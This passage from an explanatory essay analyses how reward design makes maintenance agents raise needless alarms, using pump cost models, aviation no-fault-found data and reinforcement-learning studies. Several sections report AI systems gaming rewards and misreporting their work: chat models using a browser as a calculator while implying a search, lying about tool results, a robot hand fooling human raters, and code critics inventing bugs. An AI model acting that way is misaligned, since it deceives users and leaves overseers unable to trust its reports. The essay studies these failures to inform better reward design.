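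At the pump, the equivalent would be a payment of 500 for every call on a shift that ends with the pump running. The crew repairs any fault it finds, so every shift with a call meets this condition, and an agent that calls on every shift earns 50,000 per 100 shifts, the same as with no condition. A condition on the result is useful only if an unnecessary action makes the result less likely. Otherwise, to find out whether the action contributed anything, the designer has to compare the result with what would have happened without it.

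### The fall in tool use without a bonus

When Kim and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, zooming fell from about 20% of runs to about 2%. A developer who had built a zoom tool might see that as a failure and add a bonus for using it.

They suspected that training was favouring shorter runs, since a run with a zoom takes more steps and produces more text. They had already excluded runs that exceeded the step limit from the calculation, so that these didn't count as wrong answers, and had used a version of the training method that reduces the advantage of short answers. Zooming collapsed despite both measures, and it collapsed again when they trained on a larger set of 6,000 questions, for reasons that are still unknown.

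The fall in zooming would count as silence if the agent had stopped zooming on questions where it needed to. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2% over the same period, which suggests that most of the dropped zooms were unnecessary, though some may have been needed. Banning the zoom from the start lowered final accuracy by 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that zooming early in training taught the agent something it could still use after it had mostly stopped zooming, and they compare the tool to scaffolding.

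Their best run followed from this idea. If early zooms are useful because they show the agent more of the picture, then the developer should encourage variety and not the number of zooms. Kim and colleagues added a term for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over possible next words. The strength of the term depended on the current entropy:

strength = 0.03 × (0.9 − current entropy), or zero if entropy is above 0.9

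The pressure for variety thus switches off once there is enough variety. A fixed strength had worked badly, because a small one had no effect and a large one could produce answers in mixed languages or endless repetition. With the adjustable version, the agent's zooms overlapped less (0.494) and accuracy reached 62.9%, although the agent was zooming in only about 3% of its runs by the end. That accuracy is the run's highest at any point, so comparing it with final figures slightly favors the adjustable version. When a ban on zooming was added to the pressure for variety, accuracy was only 57.8%, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain.

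So a drop in how often an agent uses a tool isn't evidence of a faulty reward unless a check shows that the results also got worse.

### Using the browser as a calculator

Some of OpenAI's chat models have used a web browser without searching for anything. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) defines "calculator hacking" as using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though a search had taken place. For instance, when asked a question that calls for up-to-date sources, the model might enter a sum in the browser and then answer as if it had looked the matter up. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

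In December 2025, OpenAI wrote on its alignment research blog that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Under such a reward, typing a sum into the browser earns as much as a real search and takes less work, because the model has no pages to read or reconcile with its answer. Williams and colleagues do not describe the faulty rule, including how much reward an empty browser call earned or what other conditions applied.

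The behaviour is a false report, because a browser call suggests to the user that the question needed outside information and that the model went to get it, and neither is true. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes a later model's safety tests, lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name suggests the bug may not be the only explanation, since a model that has opened no pages has none to cite. Both explanations could be true, and a developer who believed only one might correct the reward for browser calls and forget to check the citations, or the reverse.

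The behaviour was still present in later models, though rare. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 model replies for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. The rate roughly tripled, and it was far higher than the researchers had forecast before looking at the GPT-5.4 measurements.

These rates are uncertain. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the replies with access to their hidden reasoning, and it may have mislabelled some. At that rate, the sample of about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 would contain only around twenty cases. The sample also left out business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied as much from week to week within one model's release as they did between models, partly because OpenAI changes the instructions that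 its models receive. Part of the increase may therefore come from changes in how people used the model. Even so, the behaviour still occurred two releases later, whatever OpenAI did about the original bug.

OpenAI also tracks lying about tools, in which a model misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result and attributes it to a tool. The rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 206.8 in GPT-5.4. A developer could remove any reward for inventing a search by rewarding only browser calls that appear in the log. Calculator hacking would still be rewarded, because it leaves a real call in the log. Catching it requires checking what the model typed into the browser.

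The other behaviour is "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification and doesn't finish the task. It resembles a needless repair call, except that it wastes the user's time instead of the crew's. Its rate fell from 45.0 to 17.6 between the same two models. Williams and colleagues don't link it to any particular reward, and a model might ask too many questions simply because it is cautious, so the resemblance doesn't prove that this is false triggering.

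Human judges can also be deceived by an action that only looks useful. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to pick up an object by having people compare video clips of its attempts. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, without changing the rest of the method. The equivalent for calculator hacking would be to show the judge the text of each browser call.

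### Invented bugs

Code review is closer to the pump example, because a reviewer's job is to raise an alarm about a fault that may or may not exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of code, using people's ratings to reward the kind of critique they preferred. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the model also reported bugs that weren't there, and the paper warns that these could lead a human reviewer into mistakes.

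An invented bug has the same effect as a false report, because a programmer has to spend time finding out that the code is fine. The reward may not be the cause, since language models invent facts in many settings where nobody has rewarded them for finding problems, and an uncertain critic can also report a bug by mistake. As with needless calls at the pump, retraining the critic with a smaller reward for each reported bug would help to separate these explanations.

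We can at least calculate when a payment would encourage invention. Suppose a critic earns b for each reported bug that turns out to be real and loses f for each that doesn't. If the probability that a suspected bug is real is p, reporting it pays when pb is greater than (1 − p)f, which means when

p > f / (b + f)

If f is zero, the critic loses nothing for an invented bug, so any suspicion is worth reporting. If f equals b, the critic should report a bug only when it is more likely than not to be real. A designer who finds missed bugs much worse than wasted checks will want a threshold between these two, and will have to accept some invented bugs.

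McAleese and colleagues dealt with this trade-off after training. They had the model write several critiques and chose among them with a rule that could favour longer or shorter lists of problems. Critiques chosen for longer lists caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. They also found that people working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

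## What needless alarms and repairs cost a plant

Most of the evidence comes from conventional alarm systems and human mechanics, much of it in aviation. It shows what needless alarms and repairs cost, but not that learning agents have caused any of these losses. Designers need to know the cost because the plant's alarm threshold depends on the full cost of calling a crew, and the crew's invoice is only part of that.

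### Labour, parts and downtime

The 1,000 for a call to the pump has to cover everything the plant loses when the crew comes, including lost production if the crew must stop the pump to open it. Suppose a stoppage costs 3,000 on top of the crew's 1,000. The plant's threshold for calling then rises from 5% to 20%. An alarm from the detector that catches 90% of faults means a 27% chance of a fault, so the plant should still answer it. But if a call cost more than about 5,400, the plant would save money by switching the detector off. A designer who counts only the crew's invoice can thus train an agent to call too often, even without adding a bonus.

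In *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, Thomas and Weiss (2020) used a survey of US manufacturers to estimate national costs for 2016. They work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory.

| Item | Estimate for 2016, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Machinery maintenance | 57.3 |
| Extra spending because of faults and failures | 16.3 |
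| Extra stock held in case of maintenance problems | 0.9 |
| Sales lost through preventable delays and defects | 100.2 |
| Preventable downtime | 18.1 |
| Preventable defects | 0.8 |

Manufacturers spent 74.5 billion on the first three items. The last three, which are preventable losses, total 119.1 billion, about 1.6 times as much. Lost sales make up 84% of those losses, so a designer who counted only repair bills and idle machines would miss most of the damage from a breakdown and set the penalty for a missed fault too low.

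None of these totals separates needless maintenance from the rest. They also leave out food, chemicals and petroleum, so they don't describe a refinery.

The survey does show why a plant shouldn't simply aim for fewer repairs. A later analysis, *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery* (Thomas and Weiss, 2021), compared plants that mostly wait for machines to fail with plants that service them on a schedule or in response to measurements such as vibration. The half that relied more on schedules and measurements had 52.7% less unplanned downtime and 78.5% fewer defects. Well-run plants may also do better for other reasons, so we can't attribute the whole difference to maintenance. Still, the comparison gives no support for an agent that saves money by not raising alarms.

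The estimates remain rough. The later analysis puts total costs and losses at an average of $222.0 billion a year, compared with $193.6 billion in the earlier one. According to NIST, published estimates of maintenance costs range from 15% to 70% of the cost of the goods produced, so a plant's own records are a better guide than an industry average. *Risk-Informed Operations and Maintenance Decision Making Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Spangler and Agarwal, 2022) reports that operations and maintenance together can take up to 66% of a nuclear plant's yearly operating budget.

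### Parts removed with no fault found

Aviation comes closer to measuring needless repairs, because a workshop tests the parts that mechanics remove. If the workshop can't reproduce the reported fault, it labels the part "no fault found". *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual sequence. A crew member or a built-in test reports a problem, a mechanic replaces the suspected unit, the workshop finds nothing wrong with it, and it goes back into stock.

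Khan and colleagues report that most engineers who work on aircraft electronics estimate that 30% to 50% of removed parts show no fault when tested. According to FlightGlobal, a British Airways engineer told an industry meeting in September 1995 that the airline found no fault in 38% of the electronic units it removed and tested, at a cost of £34 million a year. At the same meeting, Thai Airways reported a rate above 50% for one type of unit on its Boeing 747-400s. Both airlines' figures are self-reported and three decades old.

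A higher figure for the F-35 fighter rests on weaker evidence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*, a congressman told a hearing that the aircraft's diagnostic software had a false-positive rate of 80%, a number he had heard on a visit to an air base.

Khan and colleagues give an example. A fleet flies 30,000 hours a year, and one type of unit fails every 300 hours, so there are 100 returns a year. Each return costs £10,000. If the workshop finds no fault in half of the returned units, the operator spends £500,000 a year on those units. At 30%, the low end of the engineers' estimate, it spends £300,000.

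A high rate doesn't prove that anyone is removing too many parts. The pump is sound 73% of the time when its detector sends out the crew, yet the detector still saves the plant 29,300 per 100 shifts. At the pump's costs, alarms would be well worth answering even if 80% were false, because the plant breaks even when one in twenty is real. Whether 38% was too high for British Airways depends on what its alternatives would have cost, including the cost of delayed flights and of aircraft flying with unrepaired faults.

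The rate is also a share of the parts removed, not of the alarms, so it can be high even when every alarm is correct. If a mechanic responds to a correct alarm but can't tell which of two units is faulty and removes both, the workshop will find no fault in one of them, and the rate is 50%. If three units are removed for each fault, the rate is 67%.

Some of the parts that pass the test are faulty. A loose connection may fail only when it is cold or vibrating, so a bench test in a warm workshop can miss it. Ilarslan, Ungar and Ilarslan (2016), in *An economic analysis of false alarms and no fault found events*, use probabilities to estimate how many of the units that pass are good and how many are faulty. Suppose mechanics remove 100 units, 60 of them faulty, and the workshop's test catches 90% of faults. The test passes 6 faulty units along with the 40 good ones. The no-fault-found rate is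 then 46%, although only 40% of the removals were needless, and about one in eight of the units returned to stock will fail again.

Those 6 units show that a result of "no fault found" doesn't prove an agent's report was false. If the designer treats every such result as a false report, the agent loses reward for 10% of its correct reports, and training will make it less likely to report the faults that are hardest to confirm.

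### Why people replace parts they don't need to

Mechanics often know that some of the parts they remove probably work. In Aviation Today's *Avoiding NFF* (2005), a vice president at Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics, says that some airlines send in two or three components for a single pilot report. He says that for the airline, the expense "pales in comparison to delaying an aircraft". Sending in extra parts can be a good decision, for the same reason that the pump's owner should accept many needless visits to avoid a breakdown. But the manufacturer pays much of the cost of testing a part under warranty, so the airline has little reason to be selective.

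Hockley and Lacey (2017), in *A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force*, found a similar arrangement inside one organisation. They surveyed and then interviewed more than 70 people who maintained seven types of military aircraft. Mechanics often replaced several units at once to get an aircraft back into service sooner. The cost of testing the good units fell further down the repair chain, and Hockley and Lacey conclude that the mechanics had no incentive to avoid the practice.

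The formula for an agent's threshold fits these cases if we replace the charge per call with the share of the cost that the decision-maker pays. If the pump's maintenance department paid only 200 of the 1,000 for each call, but the whole 20,000 for a breakdown, a threshold of 1% would minimize its costs. Even honest, careful staff could then call the crew at probabilities between 1% and 5%, where a call costs the plant more than it saves on average. An agent whose reward includes the department's budget but not the plant's would learn to do the same.

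Scarce spares made the problem worse in the Royal Air Force. When the right part wasn't available, mechanics sometimes fitted whatever was in stock. The supply system recorded demand for the part they used and bought more of it, while the part they needed stayed out of stock. Hockley and Lacey call this a "phantom supply chain".

Their interviews also suggest that official rates are too low. Many mechanics believed that colleagues under-recorded cases in which they found no fault, partly out of pride and partly because they felt they had to show they had done something. Some wrote that a unit had "tested satis" (satisfactorily), which kept the case out of the statistics. Replacing a unit that wasn't at fault could also be recorded as a successful repair. Interviews can't establish how common this was, but a designer should know about it before training an agent on old maintenance logs, because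 a needless replacement followed by a good flight looks the same there as a repair that worked.

### Repairs that cause failures

A needless visit can also leave a machine in worse condition. To inspect the pump, the crew has to stop it, break a seal and take off the casing. They may refit the seal badly, leave a bolt loose, let dirt into a bearing or install a defective new part. The repair usually justifies this risk when the pump has a fault, but a visit to a sound pump can't improve it and may damage it. According to Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, unnecessary maintenance can speed up wear, and every job brings a chance of error.

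The best-known evidence comes from two British squadrons at Ballykelly in Northern Ireland, which in July 1943 had about 40 Liberator bombers but only about 20 ready to fly at any time. Ignizio (2010), in *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness*, describes how the biologist C. H. Waddington and his colleagues investigated by testing the accepted view that more frequent inspections would prevent more breakdowns. They plotted the number of unscheduled repairs against the flying hours since an aircraft's last scheduled inspection.

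The records showed that repairs rose soon after an inspection and then fell, settling at roughly 6 in every 10 hours by the time the next inspection was due. If the inspections had been preventing breakdowns, the pattern should have been almost the opposite, with repairs rarest just after an inspection and more common as the next one approached. Waddington concluded that inspection was doing harm by "disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs".

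The rise after an inspection might have had other causes, such as crews looking harder for problems in an aircraft just back from servicing. The level stretch that followed is better evidence for inspecting less often. Since breakdowns weren't becoming more frequent after 40 or 50 hours, the squadrons could probably have waited somewhat longer without much risk. The plot can't show what would have happened at 100 hours, because no aircraft went that long.

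After the air force adopted the group's recommendations, the effective size of the fleet grew by more than 60%. A column from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, links the improvement to longer maintenance intervals and less scheduled work. Ignizio also lists a review of which components to inspect, better scheduling of mechanics and clearer written instructions. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the growth came from doing less work on sound aircraft.

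Two engineers at United Airlines, Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap, later came to a similar conclusion without knowing of Waddington's work, which had stayed secret for 30 years. According to STLE's *Sometimes less is better*, their 1978 report for the US Department of Defense found that preventive maintenance raised the failure rate in some cases. That limit is important because Thomas and Weiss found much less downtime at plants that did more preventive and predictive work. Both findings can be true if servicing helps machines that are wearing out and harms machines that aren't. An agent with good sensors could be useful because it can tell which machines are wearing out, but it loses that advantage if it calls for maintenance without need.

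None of this evidence gives an error rate for a modern pump, so we assume that each visit has a 1% chance of a mistake that makes the pump break down before anyone can call again. That adds 200 to the average cost of a call and raises the plant's threshold from 5% to 6%.

| Policy | Visits per 100 shifts | Cost with no mistakes | Cost with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
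| 90% detector | 6.7 | 10,700 | 12,040 |
| Call every shift | 100 | 100,000 | 120,000 |

The crew's mistakes barely change the case for the detector, but if an agent calls the crew every shift, those mistakes cost its owner 20,000, as much as one ordinary breakdown.

Some mistakes will instead show up later as faults that the agent can report, which matters if the designer rewards only the faults that the crew confirms. If each confirmed fault earns 500 and one needless visit in a hundred leaves such a fault behind, a needless call earns the agent 5 on average. A false report can thus create a real need for repair, without the agent having to touch the pump's controls or plan anything. Almost any charge per call would outweigh the 5, but with no charge the agent has a slight incentive to send mechanics to a working pump.

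### More alarms than an operator can handle

So far we have assumed that someone deals with every alarm. But one operator in a large plant may watch over hundreds of machines, so a false-alarm rate that looks harmless for a single pump can produce more alarms than the operator can handle.

Suppose an operator watches 200 pumps like ours during an eight-hour shift, with an agent on each. If every agent uses the 90% detector, the operator receives about 13 alarms per shift, or one every 36 minutes. If every agent relies on the cruder sensor, which reacts in half of all shifts when the pump is healthy, the operator receives 102 alarms, or one every 4.7 minutes. If every agent earns 500 per call and so calls every shift, the operator receives 200, or one every 2.4 minutes.

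The British guide EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2, both widely used for alarm systems, treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in normal running, or about 48 in our eight-hour shift. The 90% detectors stay well below that limit and leave room for alarms from other equipment, while the agents that call every shift exceed it four times over. A designer who tests one agent on one pump won't see this problem, because the limit covers all the alarms an operator receives.

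Averages also don't show the moments when alarms matter most. A dip in the power supply could disturb all 200 pumps at once and give every agent good reason to call within the same minute. The operator would then have to find the few urgent alarms among many that were correct but not urgent.

An explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists an excessive number of alarms among the failings, because it made the operators' response to the emergency less effective. The control room displays also lacked an overview of the process, which might have helped the operators pick out the important alarms.

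The alarms were only part of the cause of the explosion. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. The refinery had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. The alarms were not necessarily false, since a correct alarm can still distract operators from a more urgent one. The valve problem was the opposite of a needless alarm, because the reassuring signal gave operators no reason to look for a real fault.

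The harm from a needless alarm depends on when it arrives. It may waste a minute of the operator's time on a quiet night, but during an emergency it could delay the response to something dangerous. In that case, a fixed penalty of 1,000 per call in the agent's reward would be far too low.

### When the crew stops answering

People who keep finding nothing wrong when they respond to alarms may start to ignore them, including the real ones. We can calculate the harm this would do at the pump.

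With the 90% detector, 100 shifts produce 1.8 real alarms and 4.9 false ones. If the crew answers all of them, the plant's total cost is 10,700. Now suppose the crew answers only a share r of the alarms, chosen without regard to which are real. Each ignored alarm saves the cost of a visit, but an ignored real alarm leads to a breakdown. The total becomes

cost = 40,000 − 29,300r

If the crew answers half the alarms, the plant pays 25,350, more than twice as much as before. Each percentage-point drop in the response rate costs the plant 293.

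Crews differ in how far their response rate falls. One simple assumption is that a crew answers alarms about as often as alarms turn out to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. If 27% of alarms are real, the crew answers about 27% of all alarms. The next table applies this assumption to detectors that all catch 90% of faults but raise different numbers of false alarms.

| False alarms per 100 shifts | Share of alarms that are real | Cost if the crew answers every alarm | Cost if the crew matches its response to that share |
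|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| 1 | 64% | 6,800 | 18,700 |
| 4.9 | 27% | 10,700 | 32,100 |
| 20 | 8% | 25,800 | 38,800 |
| 98 | 2% | 103,800 | 41,200 |

Each false alarm costs the plant 1,000 if the crew answers every alarm, but about 5,400 if the crew answers alarms only as often as they tend to be true. In the second case, the 4.9 false alarms raise the total cost from 5,800 to 32,100. Almost all of that increase comes from breakdowns that the detector had correctly predicted.

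Under this assumption, the first few false alarms do the most damage. The first one per 100 shifts costs the plant nearly 12,900, because it reduces the trust of a crew that had believed every alarm. At 20 per 100 shifts, trust is already so low that one more makes little difference. A plant that cuts false alarms from 20 to 10 might therefore see only a modest benefit and give up, although most of the possible saving would come from removing the last few.

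In the bottom row, where nearly every alarm is false, the crew's distrust saves the plant money. A crew that answers every alarm costs the plant 103,800, while a crew that ignores most of them costs it 41,200. The two columns are equal when 5% of alarms are real, which is the plant's own threshold. But even the crew that ignores most alarms leaves the plant slightly worse off than it would be with no detector, which would cost it 40,000.

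Probability matching is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the crew ignores alarms at random. A mechanic who can check a pressure gauge first will ignore more of the false alarms and fewer of the real ones. If fewer than 5% of the ignored alarms are real, ignoring them saves the plant money. A crew that knew the costs would also have no reason to ignore alarms that are right 27% of the time, and a manager could explain this to them.

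The plant can find out which kind of crew it has by recording which alarms people ignore and the pump's condition each time. A designer needs that record both before and after training. Simulated crews usually come whenever the agent calls, so a false alarm in simulation costs 1,000 no matter how many came before it. The agent could then learn a policy that costs little in training but much more once real mechanics start ignoring its alarms.

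## Rewarding low running costs instead of repairs

The most direct remedy is to give the agent no reward for calling the crew and to subtract the plant's costs from its reward. At the pump, the agent would lose 1,000 for each call and 20,000 for each missed fault. Its alarm threshold would then be 1,000/20,000, or 5%, the same as the plant's. Its total reward would be the negative of the plant's total cost, so a policy would earn more reward whenever it cost the plant less.

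Under this reward, the agent loses 1,000 for a false report. It also loses at least 1,000 if it damages the pump and then calls the crew, because it is charged for a visit it could have avoided. Failing to report any fault leads to a large loss too.

Marugán, Pinar-Pérez and García Márquez (2024), in *A reinforcement learning agent for maintenance of deteriorating systems*, trained an agent on a reward of this kind. Their simulated machine wears until it fails, and at each inspection the agent can leave it alone, repair it or replace it. Repairs become less effective each time, so the agent must eventually replace the machine. The agent loses 600 for a repair, 3,500 for a replacement and another 2,000 if the machine has already failed. Over 1,000 inspections, the trained agent made about 44 repairs and 19 replacements, and left the machine alone 94% of the time. The machine failed about once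 every 3,000 inspections.

### When a payment for maintenance is still safe

A designer can sometimes keep the reward for maintenance. In *Potential, Challenges and Future Directions for Deep Learning*, Fink, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a scheme that bases the reward on the profit a machine earns. The agent receives R_h, the whole profit, if it leaves the machine alone and the machine survives. It receives R_m, the profit minus the cost of maintenance, if it maintains the machine, and R_l, the profit minus the larger cost of a failure, if the machine fails.

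With a fault probability of p, leaving the machine alone earns (1 − p)R_h + pR_l on average. Maintaining it pays when R_m is higher than that, which means when

p > (R_h − R_m) / (R_h − R_l)

Suppose the pump earns 3,000 per shift. Then R_h is 3,000, R_m is 2,000 and R_l is −17,000, so the threshold is 1,000/20,000, or 5%. The agent receives 2,000 every time it calls, but it still calls exactly when doing so benefits the plant, because it receives 3,000 for not calling when the pump is sound.

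As long as R_h is higher than R_m, the agent loses by calling maintenance to a pump that is certainly sound. If the designer raised R_m to 3,000, the threshold would be zero and the agent would lose nothing by calling every shift. The same happens if the designer pays 2,000 for a call and forgets to pay anything for a quiet shift. The threshold can still be wrong when R_h is above R_m. For example, setting R_m at 2,500 lowers it to 2.5%, as the earlier bonus of 500 per call did.

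### Paying for output alone

Rewarding results can still produce needless repairs if the reward doesn't penalize them. *Reinforcement Learning based Condition-oriented Maintenance Scheduling for Flow Line Systems* (Lamprecht, Wurst and Huber, 2021) compares two rewards on a simulated production line with five machines and one maintenance crew. Servicing a working machine takes 5 time steps, repairing a broken one takes 20, and waiting takes 1.

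The first reward was the number of parts the line finished between decisions. The second subtracted 0.5 for a service, 1.5 for a repair after a breakdown and a small amount for lost production. Waiting had no penalty while every machine worked, but a penalty of 5 if any machine was broken. The table gives averages for runs of 400 time steps on two lines, one with machines of very different speeds and one with similar machines.

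| Line | Reward | Services | Repairs after a breakdown | Waits | Parts finished | Maintenance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different machines | Output only | 70.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 63.8 | 38.7 |
| Different machines | Costs | 46.1 | 2.2 | 127.7 | 65.4 | 26.2 |
| Similar machines | Output only | 55.3 | 6.4 | 0 | 56.0 | 36.4 |
| Similar machines | Costs | 60.3 | 1.0 | 79.1 | 98.1 | 31.9 |

On the first line, the agent rewarded only for output performed 53% more services than the agent with the cost-based reward and finished slightly fewer parts. It never chose to wait. On a wear scale where machines break at 10, it serviced some machines at an average level of 2.5, while the other agent let every machine reach at least 6.1.

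Lamprecht and colleagues attribute the extra services to the lack of a penalty for maintenance. The timing of the reward may also have contributed. A service lasts five steps, so the agent's next reward includes five steps of output, compared with one step after a wait. Training discounts rewards once per decision, however long the action takes, so longer actions yield more parts before the next discount. If the rest of the line keeps running during a service, this gives the agent an extra incentive to service machines. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but a designer can avoid the problem by discounting according to elapsed time.

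On the second line, both agents carried out about 61 or 62 repairs and services in total. The agent with the cost-based reward did more of this work before a breakdown, when it takes a quarter as long as after one, and finished 75% more parts. A designer who looked only at the rise in services would have wrongly concluded that this agent was servicing machines without need.

Lamprecht and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each reward, and ended up with a discount factor of 0.870 for the output reward and 0.993 for the cost reward. Some of the difference between the two agents' results may come from these settings.

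The cost-based reward also had to discourage the agent from doing nothing. Penalizing lost production at every step of a repair could deter maintenance so strongly that the agent would just wait. Lamprecht and colleagues therefore divided the penalty by the number of steps until the next decision. With their figures, the penalty is 0.02 for a 5-step service and 0.005 for a 20-step repair, so lost production hardly counts. The main incentive to act is the penalty of 5 for waiting while a machine is broken.

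The agent can avoid that charge by working on any machine, even one that isn't broken. Servicing a working machine costs 0.5, while repairing the broken one costs 1.5. In one run, the agent serviced the other four machines before repairing the broken one. Lamprecht and colleagues say that this prevented more breakdowns, which is plausible because the other machines were also worn. But the reward also favored this order, and a single run isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

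### Paying less for early replacement

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance*, kept a payment for maintenance but made it depend on timing. Their system has two agents. One decides whether to replace an aircraft engine, and the other decides how long to wait before the next inspection. If the first agent replaces an engine after t cycles of use, it earns

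c_1 t − c_0 if the engine still has plenty of life left

c_2 t − c_0 if the engine is near the end of its life

−c_3 t − c_0 if the engine is dangerously close to failure

The constants are all positive, and c_2 is larger than c_1, so the agent earns less for replacing an engine too early. If an engine fails before the agent replaces it, the agent receives a much larger fixed penalty.

Leaving a healthy engine alone earns nothing at the time, so once c_1 t is larger than c_0, replacing the engine earns more at that moment, which breaks the condition for a safe payment. The agent still has a reason to wait because the payment grows with the engine's age. Suppose c_1 is 1, c_2 is 2, c_0 is 20 and engines last 200 cycles. Replacing an engine every 50 cycles earns 30 each time, or 120 over 200 cycles, while replacing it once at cycle 190 earns 360. Each payment covers only the cycles since the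 last replacement, so the agent can't increase its total by replacing engines more often, though heavy discounting could make it prefer smaller payments now.

In a test on 130 engines, the system replaced every engine before it failed, with an average of 8.4 cycles left and never more than 20. A simpler rule, which replaced an engine when its predicted life fell below 12 cycles, also avoided every failure but replaced 12 engines with more than 20 cycles left. The system avoided every failure partly by luck, since in ten repetitions on the same engines, an average of 0.5 engines per repetition failed before being replaced.

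Every engine in the test needed one replacement whatever the agent did, so the design could change when replacements happened but not how many there were. Chen and Liu also compare whole systems that differ in several ways, so their results don't show how much the smaller reward for early replacement contributed.

### A reward that left out lost production

In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) used records of six bearings that had run until they failed. Their simulation lasts 8,000 steps, and one crew can service one bearing per step. Each running bearing costs 1 per step, a service costs 25, and a failure costs between 100 and 10,000, depending on the experiment. The crew can't restore a failed bearing, which adds no further costs.

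An agent trained with DQN, a common learning method, let all six bearings fail at every penalty up to 5,000. At a penalty of 100, its total cost was 8,134. That is exactly six penalties (600) plus the bearings' combined lifetimes (7,534), so the agent didn't service any of them.

This policy also had the lowest total cost over the full 8,000 steps at those penalties. Keeping six bearings running costs about 48,000, and the reward includes nothing for the work they do. For comparison, Lee and colleagues used a planning program that ruled out any schedule with a failure. Its schedule cost 49,176, which implies 49 services, since each adds 24 after subtracting the running cost it saves.

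A designer would make the same mistake with the pump by charging the agent for electricity but not for lost production. The agent would then save money by letting the pump break. At a failure penalty of 10,000, keeping the bearings running was cheaper than letting them fail, but the DQN agent still let an average of 5.7 of the six fail, so leaving lost production out of the reward wasn't the only problem.

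Lee and colleagues tried two ways to make the agents more reliable. The first multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training. The DQN agent still made no repairs when the original penalty was 5,000 or less. The agent trained with PPO, another learning method, had already been doing some maintenance. With the larger penalty, its failures fell in some settings and rose in others.

The second was an action mask, a rule that limits which actions the agent can choose. Whenever a working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left, the agent had to service a bearing, but it could choose which one. At the lowest penalty, the DQN agent's failures fell only from 6 to 5, while its cost rose from 8,134 to 33,703.

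That total matches the cost of servicing the longest-lived bearing 853 times and letting the other five fail. The mask would have forced 850 services while those five wore out and another 3 afterwards. If this reconstruction from the costs is correct, the mask turned an inactive agent into one that made hundreds of needless repairs and still neglected the bearings that needed them. A mask that required the agent to service the most worn bearing would have prevented this.

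The mask worked better with PPO. At a penalty of 5,000, the PPO agent had no failures, but its cost of 58,846 implies that it performed about 450 services, nine times as many as the planner. The planner's result depended on knowing how much life each bearing had left, and the planner took about 90 minutes to compute each simulated run, compared with 10 seconds for a trained agent.

### Wrong prices and inflated penalties

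A plant rarely knows its costs exactly, but with the 90% detector, the estimated cost of a pump breakdown can be well off without changing what the agent does. An alarm means a 27% chance of a fault, so the agent will answer alarms as long as the designer enters a breakdown cost above about 3,700. Below that figure, it stops answering them, and the plant's cost rises from 10,700 to 40,000.

The designer has less room for error in the breakdown cost with the crude sensor, which reacts to every fault and also raises an alarm in half of all shifts without one. The plant should ignore this sensor, but the agent will answer every alarm if the designer enters more than 25,500 for a breakdown instead of 20,000. Adding a 30% safety margin to the breakdown cost would therefore produce 49 needless calls per 100 shifts.

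Marugán and colleagues retrained their agent with different prices to see how its policy would change. The machine stayed the same, so we can also treat the new prices as mistakes and calculate what each agent's actions would cost at the original prices. The table gives the results for 1,000 inspections.

| Prices used in training | Repairs | Replacements before failure | Failures | Cost at the original prices |
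|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1 | 18.5 | 0.31 | 93,100 |
| Repair costs 300, not 600 | 46.2 | 18.0 | 0.28 | 92,200 |
| Repair costs 1,500, not 600 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 0.80 | 90,100 |
| Downtime costs 500, not 2,000 | 28.3 | 18.4 | 1.10 | 87,500 |

Raising the price of a repair to 1,500 halved the number of repairs, while lowering it to 300 made little difference. The agent trained on the correct prices had the highest costs, so training had evidently not found the cheapest policy. Marugán and colleagues say that tuning their largely standard settings might improve the agent's performance. Even a designer who has entered every price correctly should add up what the trained agent's actions cost.

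The cheapest agent in the table let the machine fail more than three times as often as the first agent did. If each failure really cost more than about 9,000 in downtime, that agent would be more expensive than the first one.

An inflated downtime penalty leads to unnecessary repairs. With the same figures, if downtime really costs 500 but the designer enters 2,000 to be safe, the agent makes 44 repairs instead of 28 and the plant pays about 8% more. An owner who can't tolerate failures could instead keep the prices accurate and set an explicit limit on failures, as the planner for the six bearings did.

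### Costs that arrive late

The 20-shift delay that raises the pump agent's threshold to 41% at a discount factor of 0.9 raises it only to 6.1% at 0.99.

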